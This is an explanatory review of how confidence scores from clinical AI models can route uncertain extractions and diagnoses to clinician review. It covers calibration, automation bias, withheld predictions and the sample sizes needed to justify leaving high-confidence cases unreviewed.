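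The team trained four copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, to extract one type each. Each copy also produces a logit, which the sigmoid function turns into a confidence score. On 256 validation sentences, the researchers tried every threshold from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01. They measured quality with a match score, which divides the number of correct entities by the total of correct, spurious and missed ones. For each type, they recorded the lowest threshold that reached a target match score:

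| Type of entity | Target 0.80 | Target 0.85 | Target 0.90 | Target 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 | never reached |
| Finding definitely present | 0.36 | 0.91 | never reached | never reached |
| Finding definitely absent | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Uncertain finding | never reached | never reached | never reached | never reached |

No threshold worked for uncertain findings, and only 49 per cent of the model's predictions of that type were right. The researchers therefore send every report with a predicted uncertain finding to manual review, whatever its score. However, their results table lists a threshold of 0.00 for uncertain findings in every configuration. A threshold of 0.00 lets the software accept every prediction of that type, so the published totals may not reflect the manual review rule.

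With strict thresholds, the software accepted 140 of 255 test reports, which had a match score of 0.92. The 115 it sent for review scored 0.77, so confidence separated easier text from harder. Shetty and colleagues estimate that this approach would cut annotation time by 55 per cent, from 510 minutes to 230.

The 255 "reports" appear to be single sentences, because the team had split a test set of 100 reports into 511 sentences and used half of them here. The time estimate uses two minutes per sentence, although the paper gives one to three minutes for a whole report. The 255 sentences amount to about 50 reports, or 100 minutes of work at two minutes per report. Abstractors could save 55 per cent of that time if they read only the flagged sentences. If they had to read every report with a flagged sentence in full, they would save very little, because only about 5 per cent of reports would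 have no flagged sentences, assuming five sentences per report and an independent 55 per cent chance that each passes.

Confidence scores also cannot flag a finding that the model left out, because the software scores only what the model extracts. For every 100 findings that were definitely present, the model missed about 23 and added about 8 spurious ones. Checking low-scoring extractions would catch some of the spurious findings, but a reviewer would have to read the text to notice the missed ones.

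Information missing from the notes can cause similar problems in later steps. In *Unknown is not normal* (2026), a language model extracted the inputs for clinical risk scores from case reports. For HEART, a risk score for patients with chest pain, the reports contained enough information to determine the result in only 13 per cent of 125 cases. Treating the missing inputs as normal gave the right risk category in only 22 per cent.

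### Token probabilities on the same task

Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, also had to reject every uncertain finding in RadGraph. They extracted entities with GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick and scored each extraction by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. For each type of entity, they looked for the lowest threshold at which at most 10 per cent of accepted extractions were wrong. Only 31 per cent of GPT-4.1's uncertain findings and 44 per cent of Llama's were right, and no threshold brought either model within the limit.

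With one confidence threshold for all types, 59 per cent of GPT-4.1's extractions went to review, compared with only 20 per cent of Llama's, although the two models were about equally accurate. Llama's scores separated right from wrong extractions better, so more of its extractions could be accepted without review.

In the paper's own tests, 12.4 per cent of GPT-4.1's accepted extractions and 13.0 per cent of Llama's were wrong, above the 10 per cent limit that the paper describes as a guarantee. The method picks the loosest threshold that meets the limit on one half of the data and leaves no margin for chance, so the error rate on the other half can easily exceed the limit.

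The same paper shows that a single threshold can hide a high error rate in one part of the data. GPT-4.1 extracted 128,906 entities from US drug labels. For 110,664 of them, the researchers had both a confidence score and an assessment by a second model, GPT-5-mini, which judged 97.7 per cent of these fully correct. With a 5 per cent error limit, one threshold for the whole set accepts every entity, even though only 74 per cent of those from the section on use in children were correct. That section supplied less than 2 per cent of the entities but about a fifth of the errors. If it had its own threshold, the software would send all of its entities to review.

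Calibration also depended on the kind of text. GPT-4.1 was mostly underconfident on drug labels and overconfident on radiology reports. Kumar likewise found that confidence on scanned invoices was well calibrated for numbers but too high for free text. When the task is only to decide whether a note reports something as present or absent, calibration can be good even before recalibration. In *Unknown is not normal*, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.014 for the stated confidence of Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.048 for the token probabilities of Qwen3.5-9B. Isotonic regression reduced both to 0.002. The two scores came from different models, so we can't tell from this result which kind of score is better.

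### Confidence from earlier decisions

Some fields require judgement as well as reading. Cancer researchers often select patients by line of therapy, meaning whether a patient is on a first, second or later course of treatment. Each time the drugs change, someone has to decide whether a new line has begun. If a patient with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, stops two drugs and later restarts them, the gap may have been a planned break or the cancer may have returned, and the reason is often missing from the record.

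Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, had GPT-5-mini make these decisions for 136 patients with myeloma. Their confidence score comes from clinicians' decisions on similar treatment changes. The software groups changes by whether the main drugs were switched, added, removed or repeated. For each group, it estimates how often clinicians declare a new line, which gives a starting estimate of the chance that the model's call is wrong. It then updates the estimate with the clinicians' checks of similar calls:

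chance of error = (calls overturned + 4 × starting estimate) / (calls checked + 4)

Suppose clinicians have judged eight restarts of the same drugs and counted two as new lines. The software adds one to the count of new lines and two to the total, which gives an estimated rate of 3/10, or 0.30. If the model calls the next restart a new line, the starting estimate of error is 0.70. If clinicians have checked three such calls and overturned two, the estimated chance of error is (2 + 2.8) / 7, or 0.69, and the confidence is 0.31. A "same line" call on the same restart would start with an error estimate of 0.30. As clinicians check more calls, the share they overturn comes to outweigh the starting estimate.

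A patient's score is the product of the model's confidence in each of its predictions about that patient. Clinicians review the lowest-scoring patients in batches. After each batch, the software updates the scores and adds the clinicians' decisions to the model's prompt as examples.

The researchers simulated this process using decisions that clinicians had already made for an earlier study. They measured how many patients clinicians would have to review before no more than 5 per cent of all patients had an undetected error:

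| How the software chooses patients | Share reviewed |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| By the model's stated confidence | 62.2% |
| By earlier clinician decisions | 44.6% |
| Perfect choice of patients with errors | 29.8% |

Selection based on earlier decisions required 28 per cent less review than selection based on stated confidence and 46 per cent less than random selection. The comparison did not include logits or token probabilities, which might have done better or worse. Stated confidence was a weak baseline because the model rated its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher for 96 per cent of its answers, so a patient's combined score depended mostly on the number of treatment changes.

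Clinicians' decisions were more informative because the model's errors clustered in a few kinds of change. Switches to a different class of drug made up 63 per cent of changes but 5 per cent of errors. Changes involving a stem-cell transplant made up 9 per cent of changes and 34 per cent of errors.

The 5 per cent figure is the error rate across all patients, reviewed or not. Among the unreviewed patients, about 9 per cent have at least one wrong prediction at that point.

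In practice, a team would not know when the error rate had fallen to 5 per cent and would have to rely on the software's estimate. That estimate fell to 5 per cent only after clinicians had reviewed a median of 56 per cent of patients, when the actual error rate was 2.1 per cent. With an estimate based on stated confidence, they would have reviewed 84 per cent. The new score still saves work, but a team that follows it would review more patients than the headline result suggests.

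All these figures come from repeated samples of 100 patients drawn from the same 136. The samples overlap heavily, so the consistent results do not show that the method would work as well for another disease or hospital.

### What 64 checks can show

A clinical-trial protocol sets out who can join a trial, what treatment they receive and when staff must see them. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) needed reliable reference answers for 23 protocols to score systems that extract this information. They gave GPT-5 each protocol and three candidate answers for every item, one from a person and two from older models. GPT-5 chose or wrote a final answer and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100.

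Two experts then checked a small share of the answers. They divided the 40 with the lowest confidence between them and confirmed 35. Both also checked 24 answers picked at random from the rest and confirmed all 24.

The random sample is too small to show that errors are rare. Even if 12 per cent of the remaining answers were wrong, a random sample of 24 would contain no errors about one time in 20. The error rate in the low-confidence group is also uncertain. It was 12.5 per cent (five errors in 40), but the true rate could plausibly be from about 4 to 27 per cent.

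The checks are weak evidence that GPT-5's stated confidence can be used to find errors. All five errors were in the low-confidence group, but this would happen about 9 per cent of the time even if confidence were unrelated to accuracy. The paper estimates that GPT-5's answers are about as accurate as those of two people working independently by hand, but the study did not include the direct comparison needed to show this. The experts were also checking GPT-5's answers rather than writing their own, and may have accepted some that they would not have written themselves.

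### Referral of uncertain diagnoses

In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that works through a whole diagnosis by requesting results from a patient's record one step at a time. At each step, a model called Jev gives a probability for every listed option, such as the next test to order, and fixed rules turn the probabilities into actions. Like OmniMed-Jev, Jev writes no text.

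After the agent reaches a diagnosis, the software sends Jev one more yes-or-no question: is this the main diagnosis for the admission? The probability of "yes" is the confidence score. On 546 past emergency admissions covering 12 diseases, this score separated right from wrong diagnoses with an AUROC of 0.83. Agreement between five runs of a language-model agent, the method that Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues tested, reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87. Running the new agent once on all the cases cost $1.31, compared with $103 to $399 for the five runs.

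The researchers set the confidence threshold at 0.70 to keep about half the cases. The agent kept 269 cases, of which it misdiagnosed four, and referred the other 277, of which it misdiagnosed 67. The researchers simulated the referral. They compared each diagnosis with the one in the record, and no clinician took over the uncertain cases.

The mix of diseases helped limit the number of cases that needed review. Of the 269 cases the agent kept, 130 were appendicitis, which it almost always diagnosed correctly. It kept only 139 of the 398 cases of other diseases, or 35 per cent, and misdiagnosed about 3 per cent of those it kept. A hospital with fewer cases of appendicitis would probably have to review a larger share of its patients.

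Bao and colleagues tested how well the score ranks cases, but not its calibration. Their published counts suggest that the score is too low to read as a probability. The agent kept 121 cases with a confidence of at least 0.70 but below 0.80, and 118 of those diagnoses (98 per cent) were right.

They also tested whether confidence falls when evidence is missing or misleading. In one test they withheld the patient's history. In another they replaced the results that would confirm the disease with normal ones. The figures are averages over five runs, except where the table gives a range:

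| Evidence available | Accuracy, all cases | Cases kept | Accuracy, kept cases | Errors kept per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 86.5% | 49.7% | 97.8–98.5% | 4–6 |
| History withheld | 59.4% | 35.1% | 97.5% | about 5 |
| Key results made normal | 22.2% | 4.2% | 84.3% | about 4 |

The agent made many more errors when the evidence was worse, but it referred nearly all the additional errors to a clinician. It did better than the token probabilities in the earlier tests by Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, which barely changed when the history was missing. However, catching these errors required more referrals. When the key results were falsely normal, the agent would have referred 96 per cent of cases, and it was wrong in about one in six of the other 4 per cent.

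If a patient's history is missing, finding it may be more useful than asking a clinician to decide without it. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) therefore tests clinical language models with three options: decide, ask for more information, or pass the case to a clinician.

With the complete record, the four errors that the agent kept all involved the gallbladder, bile ducts or pancreas, and in each case a single imaging report raised its confidence above 0.70. In one, an ultrasound report described findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis", an inflamed gallbladder, and the agent adopted that diagnosis. The recorded diagnosis was pancreatitis, and the agent had never requested the pancreatic enzyme results. Adding these results from the record did not change the agent's diagnosis, but it lowered the confidence to 0.62, which would have sent the case to a clinician. Another of the four errors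 is arguable, because the agent named the bleeding that a scan showed after an operation, while the recorded diagnosis was the disease that led to the operation.

### Fields, reports and patients

These studies differ in what they score and what a reviewer would check:

| Task | Source of the score | Unit reviewed | Did reviewers see the model's answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer charts, 2022 | Classifier's probability | One question about one chart | No, people had labelled the charts beforehand |
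| RadGraph, four small models | Logit for each entity | Sentence, described as a report | No new review, used existing labels |
| RadGraph, two general models | Token probabilities | Single entity | No new review, used existing labels |
| Lines of therapy | Earlier clinician decisions | Patient | No new review, used earlier decisions |
| Trial protocols | Stated confidence | Item or small group of items | Yes |
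| Emergency diagnoses | Probability of "yes" to a question | Hospital admission | No new review, used recorded diagnoses |

The error rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per treatment change or per patient. In the line-of-therapy study, GPT-5-mini got 7 per cent of treatment changes wrong, but roughly three in ten patients had at least one error. The per-patient rate is the relevant one if a single error can put a patient in the wrong study group.

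Whether abstractors review single fields or whole records also affects the amount of work. Suppose a database holds 100 patients with 20 fields each, and software sends the least certain 10 per cent of the fields to abstractors. If those 200 fields are scattered at random, abstractors will have to open about 88 of the 100 records. Field-level review saves time if the software shows the relevant passage beside each value. If abstractors have to search a long record for each value, it may be quicker to choose 10 or 20 patients and check all their fields.

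Most of these tests reuse answers people had already given, so they assume that a reviewer would correct every error in the queue. They cannot show whether a reviewer who sees the model's wrong answer would notice the error. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* describes a more direct test, in which four clinicians each abstracted ten patients' records by hand and corrected a model's answers for another ten.

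Babaeipour and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 13 clinical research coordinators, who reported a median of 90 minutes when correcting AI answers and 150 minutes when starting from an empty spreadsheet. The AI-assisted answers were also more accurate on average, but on trial eligibility rules they scored 94 out of 100, compared with 97 for the unassisted answers. That difference comes from only 12 completed tasks. The coordinators reviewed every answer, so the experiment did not test whether confidence scores would have directed them to the answers that needed correcting.

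## How clinicians respond to flagged and withheld predictions

The mammography simulations, like most of the tests on patient records, assume that clinicians decide referred cases as if the AI did not exist. That could be wrong even when the software hides its prediction, because clinicians can infer something from the referral itself.

### A test with 259 clinicians

Researchers tested this assumption in an online experiment on acute respiratory failure. They created 45 cases based on real hospital patients, each with a history, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each case, clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause, and chose treatments. A patient could have any combination of the three. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to determine the correct answer.

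Each of the 259 clinicians worked through nine cases, the first three without AI. In the other six, an AI tool scored each of the three conditions from 0 to 100. The clinicians were randomly assigned either to see every score (125) or to use a version that withheld some (134). Before continuing, those in the second group had to acknowledge that a withheld score did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

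The rule for withholding predictions was idealised because the researchers knew the right answers. They hid 28 of the 135 predictions, and the model was right on only about 10 per cent of those 28. It was 91 per cent accurate on the 107 they showed. A real confidence score would hide more correct predictions and show more wrong ones.

The results for those 28 predictions, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets, were:

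| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% (56–75) | 56% (46–66) | 64% (54–73) |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |

Withholding the bad predictions restored most of the lost diagnostic accuracy. It also brought unneeded treatment back to its starting level, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the bad predictions.

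The researchers describe this as a 35 per cent increase in missed treatments compared with no AI. This is a relative increase, from 31 to 42 per cent, which means 11 more missed treatments for every 100 that patients needed. The difference was statistically significant. They also report 18 per cent more missed diagnoses, presumably also a relative increase. A starting rate of 30 per cent, for example, would then rise to about 35 per cent, not 48.

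On the 107 predictions that everyone saw, diagnostic accuracy rose from 80 per cent without AI to 86 per cent in both groups. Weighting the two sets by size gives an overall accuracy of roughly 77 per cent without AI, 80 per cent with every score shown and 81 per cent with the bad scores withheld. Despite the higher accuracy, a hospital that considers a missed treatment much worse than an unneeded one might still reject withholding.

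### Why a withheld prediction is not neutral

Clinicians may have taken a missing score to mean "no disease", even though they had passed the check. Another possible reason is availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely because it comes to mind easily. The tool usually withheld only one or two of a patient's three scores. If it showed a high score for heart failure and nothing for pneumonia, the clinician may have settled on heart failure and thought less about pneumonia.

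Experience with such tools may help clinicians when predictions are withheld. The rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher with withheld predictions than without AI among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, but only 2 points higher among the 78 who had. However, the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

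The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. The cases without AI always came first, and no group did all nine cases without AI, so practice or tiredness could account for part of the change. The comparison between shown and withheld predictions is stronger because the researchers randomised it. The survey took about 20 minutes, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Clinicians might be more careful at a bedside, or they might be busier and rely on the tool more.

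### Three ways to present a doubtful case

Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.55 probability of pneumonia and the hospital wants a clinician to decide. The software could present the case in three ways:

| Display | What the clinician sees | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with score | "Pneumonia, 55 out of 100" | The clinician adopts a wrong answer |
| Flag without prediction | "No prediction for pneumonia, please assess" | The clinician takes the flag as a hint |
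| Silence | Nothing about pneumonia | The clinician assumes the model found nothing |

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, compared these displays on a simpler task. They asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs that the AI had deferred, 20 under each of four conditions: the AI's prediction, a notice that it had deferred, both, or neither. People were most accurate when they saw only the notice.

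The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half of them. Its predictions were therefore no better than a coin toss, and reviewers lost nothing by not seeing them. Predictions from a model that is right on 80 per cent of its doubtful cases would be more useful to reviewers, and hiding them might do harm.

The result suggests that a flag is better than silently withholding the prediction, at least for lay people answering one yes-or-no question. The respiratory-failure experiment does not show whether this holds for clinicians, because it had no condition in which the tool withheld a prediction without a flag. Its clinicians also saw the tool's other scores for the same patient, whereas the photograph task had only one prediction to show or hide.

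Showing the prediction with a score gives the clinician the most information, but the clinician has to use it well. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians assessed outlines that a model had drawn on spinal scans. When they could see the model's uncertainty, their average trust in the outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. These changes don't show that the physicians caught more mistakes. Trust should fall when the model is wrong, and we can't tell whether it did from an average across all outlines.

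A supporting citation can make a model's wrong answer more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with a language model's help. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, a citation raised the chance of switching to the model's answer from 34 to 77 per cent. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, a citation cut the chance of resisting the wrong answer from 92 to 35 per cent.

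Explanations helped clinicians only slightly in an earlier experiment led by Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by over 11 percentage points without explanations and by about nine with them.

### Automation bias and the missing flag

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it from aviation and monitoring work: users act on incorrect advice, and they overlook problems that the system fails to flag.

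The first effect varies widely in size between studies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 and 19.8 per cent correctly. Part of each gap comes from the help that correct suggestions gave, so the harm from wrong suggestions, compared with no AI, was probably smaller than the gap.

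*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports much less harm in a lung pathology trial. Pathologists made a harmful switch to a wrong AI answer in 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2 per cent. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so the rate per wrong prediction was 10 per cent, which is the more useful figure for a review queue, where wrong predictions are common. If 40 of 100 labels in the queue are wrong, reviewers would be misled on about four of them at that rate, and on far more at the rates in the mammography experiment.

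The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) showed automation bias in about 7 per cent of cases. They were also often reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, even when the suggestions were correct. Asking reviewers to record their own answer before seeing the model's might therefore protect them from its errors, but they would also make less use of its correct answers.

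The second form of automation bias is harder to notice because nothing appears on the screen. Suppose a tool checks 1,000 chest X-rays, 20 of which show a collapsed lung:

| Tool's result | X-rays | Collapsed lungs | Share with a collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident "present" | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Uncertain | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Confident "absent" | 930 | 1 | 0.1% |

If the tool shows an alert only for the first group, the other 980 X-rays look the same to the radiologist. About 0.6 per cent of them show a collapsed lung, so a radiologist who has learned that an X-ray with no alert is usually safe is right on average. But the risk for the 50 uncertain images is about 16 times that average. A visible flag would distinguish them from the images the tool cleared with confidence.

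The *International AI Safety Report* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. Review software that lets clinicians accept a label with one click but requires a typed reason to change it would encourage the same behaviour.

### Suppressing unreliable predictions

Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated software that hides a model's less reliable predictions from emergency clinicians. A second model, the auditor, estimates which predictions are likely to be wrong or highly uncertain, and the software hides those.

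The study took patient records, outcomes and original clinical decisions from two US hospitals, Vanderbilt University Medical Center and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, but simulated the clinicians' response to the AI. The simulated clinicians always accepted warnings about patients who were elderly, took several medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint. They accepted 20 per cent of warnings about other patients. They changed a decision only if the AI predicted a worse outcome than they had expected.

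The triage model predicted death or admission to intensive care, and the discharge model predicted a return to the emergency department within 30 days. The table gives each AUROC, with the best of three suppression rules in the last column:

| Task | AI alone | Clinicians alone | All predictions shown | Best suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
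| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

Suppression helped on the discharge task, where the AI was worse than the clinicians and showing every prediction lowered their performance to about the AI's level. On triage, where the AI was better than the clinicians, suppression did worse than showing every prediction because it also hid useful warnings. Suppression beat both the clinicians alone and the full display in only one of the four tests, where it improved on the clinicians alone by just 0.009. In the Boston discharge test, clinicians did best without the AI.

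On Vanderbilt discharges, one rule gave exactly the same results as the clinicians alone, which suggests that it hid nearly every prediction that would have changed a decision. A hospital that tests suppression should therefore count how many predictions remain visible.

The simulation assumed that clinicians would keep their original decision when the software hid a prediction, but the respiratory-failure experiment called this into question. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how users interpret a missing alert, and warn that people who learn to associate missing alerts with an unreliable model may trust the remaining alerts too much.

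### Predicting when a radiologist will disagree

Software can also direct attention to findings on which the clinician and the model are likely to disagree. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (Sanchez, Alford and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system, designed using records from DrAid, a chest X-ray tool in use at a hospital in Vietnam. Across 9,775 patients, the radiologist's final report differed from the tool's output on an average of 6.5 per cent of findings.

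In their design, if the software predicts disagreement about an urgent finding, it puts the finding at the top of the screen, and the radiologist must answer "yes" or "no" before submitting the report, without seeing the AI's answer. This might reduce missed diagnoses, since the clinician cannot skip a condition just because the tool gave no prediction. If the software expects agreement, it adds positive findings to the report automatically and leaves negative ones off the list.

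Sanchez and colleagues used real disagreements, but they used weighted coin flips to simulate a model that predicts them. When the simulated model caught 80 per cent of disagreements and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of agreements, the radiologist's estimated workload fell by 4.8 per cent. When it wrongly flagged 10 per cent of agreements, the estimated workload rose by 12 per cent.

False alarms matter so much because disagreement is rare. At the average disagreement rate, 1,000 findings would include 65 disagreements, and the predictor would catch 52 of them. It would also raise 28 false alarms at the lower false-alarm rate and 94 at the higher one. The workload figures also depend on the researchers' guesses about how long each action takes, because they did not time any radiologists.

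The radiologists wrote their reports with the AI's findings in view, so when one of them accepted a wrong prediction, the record shows agreement. A model trained on these records to predict agreement would learn to expect it in those cases, and the software would add the error to the report automatically. One radiologist also read more than 99 per cent of the images, so the model might learn that person's habits. Independent readings by several radiologists, made without the AI, would avoid both problems.

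### A queue of hard cases

Sending reviewers only low-confidence predictions gives them fewer cases, but those cases may be harder. In the respiratory-failure experiment, clinicians without AI were right on 66 per cent of the diagnoses that the model mostly got wrong and 80 per cent of the others. This supports the earlier caution that reviewers may be less accurate on the cases they are sent than on the rest.

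Hard cases probably also take longer to review. If an ordinary report takes two minutes and a doubtful one takes three, the time a hospital sets aside for 100 ordinary reports covers only 66 doubtful ones. In the 1,000-report example, where 40 of the 100 low-band labels are wrong, reviewers would find about 26 errors instead of 40. A hospital should base its review budget on how long low-confidence cases take.

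Long sessions can also cause a vigilance decrement, in which readers find fewer abnormalities over time or become less inclined to report them. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, examined this in six studies where participants read 27 to 100 images per session. Because the sets contained more abnormal images than usual, they are the closest available comparison to a confidence queue. The comparison is loose, since abnormal images can be easy to read and low-confidence images can be normal.

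In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists under time pressure did not show automation bias more often, but when they did show it, they may have moved further towards the AI's wrong answers.

A high error rate in the queue might help keep reviewers alert. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* studied auditors of mental health services before and after they began to receive AI recommendations. Their pass rates barely changed on items where they agreed with the AI less than 90 per cent of the time. The large shifts, some up and some down, were on items with over 90 per cent agreement. This could mean people judge more independently when they often find the AI wrong, though the before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

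The opposite risk is that reviewers come to distrust the model altogether. In the 1,000-report example, the model would be wrong on 40 per cent of the cases they review, but only about 10 per cent overall. Bondi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people lost trust in an AI after watching it make mistakes. A radiologist who spends the morning reviewing low-confidence predictions might dismiss a correct, high-confidence warning in the afternoon. Telling reviewers how the software chose their cases and how accurate the model is in each confidence band might reduce that risk.

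## Evidence needed before cases go unreviewed

Once a hospital stops reviewing high-confidence cases, most of the model's errors in those cases will go unnoticed, so the hospital has to measure the error rate first. Published tests can't replace this measurement, because a confidence threshold that works at one hospital may fail at another. The hospital can gather the evidence in six steps, starting with those that put no patient at risk. It should agree on the limits in the last column before seeing any results.

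| Step | Question | Result that should stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| Local cases with known answers | Does the confidence score find the model's errors here? | It ranks errors no better than chance, or clears too few cases to save useful time |
| Calibration by condition and patient group | For whom are the scores wrong? | A group has too many errors at every level of confidence, and clinicians cannot review all its cases |
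| Threshold fixed in advance | Can any threshold keep residual error within the limit? | No threshold has an upper bound within the limit |
| Silent run | Does the threshold hold on live cases? | The upper bound exceeds the limit, or the misses include a dangerous pattern |
| Prospective comparison | Are patients at least as safe as under current practice? | The results cannot rule out more harm than the agreed margin |
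| Monitoring | Is the system still safe? | Audit errors reach the alarm level, and clinicians go back to reading every case |

### Local cases with known answers

The first test should use consecutive cases from the hospital's own clinics and the exact model version, prompt and settings the hospital plans to use. Teaching collections usually have a higher proportion of patients with disease than clinics do, which changes the residual error. Suppose a model misses one in ten patients with a disease and never raises a false alarm. About 9 per cent of its "no disease" labels are wrong if half the patients have the disease, but only about 0.1 per cent are wrong if one in 100 has it.

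Experts should determine the correct answer for each test case without seeing the model's prediction. They also need to check enough high-confidence cases, since these are the ones that would go unreviewed. If the test set consists mostly of low-confidence cases because people had already reviewed those, it cannot show how often high-confidence predictions are wrong.

### How many cases are enough

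If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95 per cent upper bound, roughly 3 / *n*, which is the highest error rate that is still plausible when the sample contains no errors. When the sample does contain errors, the bound is the error rate at which that many or fewer would occur only 5 per cent of the time.

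| Cases checked | Errors found | Observed error rate | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 400 | 4 | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| 913 | 4 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

A hospital that finds four errors in 400 cases has not shown that its error rate is 1 per cent, because the true rate could easily be twice that. Many published test sets are smaller. Tang and Chen tested OmniMed-Jev on at most 200 cases per task and state that the results are not evidence of clinical readiness. Even if a model made no errors in 200 cases, the upper bound on its error rate would be 1.5 per cent.

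Using a small sample can also lead a hospital to reject a good model. If the model's true error rate is 0.5 per cent, there is only a 22 per cent chance that 300 cases will contain no errors. A hospital that requires an error-free sample will therefore usually reject the model, even though it meets the hospital's 1 per cent limit. With about 1,950 cases, the hospital could allow up to 12 errors and still show that the rate is below 1 per cent, and the same model would pass about four times in five.

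The arithmetic gives too low a bound because cases are not fully independent and auditors do not catch every error. If 300 extracted fields come from 30 patients, with ten fields each and a correlation of 0.2 between errors in the same record, they provide about as much information as 107 independent fields. The bound for a clean sample then rises from 1 to 2.8 per cent. If auditors overlook one error in five, a bound of 1 per cent becomes 1.25 per cent.

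An error limit can also be too easy to meet. If eight women in 1,000 have breast cancer, software that labels every mammogram normal has an error rate of 0.8 per cent, so it would meet a 1 per cent limit while missing every cancer. For a rare disease, the hospital should also limit the share of patients with the disease whom the model clears. To show that this share is below 1 per cent, the hospital would need to test the model on about 300 patients with cancer and find no misses. A screening programme would have to examine about 37,500 women to find that many patients.

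### Conditions and patient groups

The hospital next compares confidence with accuracy for each condition and patient group, which multiplies the number of cases it needs. Ten groups with 300 clean cases each would take 3,000 cases, and each of the ten tests would still have up to a 5 per cent chance of passing a group that should fail. To be 95 per cent confident in all ten results together, the hospital needs about 530 clean cases per group, or 5,300 in all.

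Few hospitals will have enough cases of a rare condition, or from a small minority of patients, to justify ending review for that group. They can pool cases with other hospitals, provided the model performs similarly there, or keep reviewing everyone in the group. Continued review is often easier because a small group adds little to the workload.

### A threshold fixed in advance

An upper bound is valid for one threshold that the hospital chose before looking at the test results. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent and the true error rate is just over 1 per cent at every threshold. A sample of 300 will contain no errors about 5 per cent of the time, and the hospital will then wrongly accept the threshold. If it tries 20 thresholds, with a fresh sample of 300 for each, at least one will pass about 63 per cent of the time. If it tests all 20 on the same cases, the results are correlated, so the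 chance of a false pass is lower than 63 per cent but can still be well above 5 per cent. The same problem arises when a hospital tries several prompts or confidence scores and reports the bound for the best one.

The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of cases and test it once on another. A hospital with too few cases to split can instead test a list of thresholds in an order it has fixed beforehand, from the strictest to the loosest, and stop at the first failure. This example uses 2,000 past cases and a limit of 2 per cent:

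| Confidence threshold | Cases left unread | Errors among them | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 1.3% | pass |
| 0.97 | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% | 1.4% | pass |
| 0.95 | 1,300 | 16 | 1.2% | 1.9% | pass |
| 0.90 | 1,500 | 27 | 1.8% | 2.5% | fail, stop |

The hospital adopts a threshold of 0.95. If it had looked only at the observed rate, as Shrestha and Kim did in their extraction study, it would have picked 0.90.

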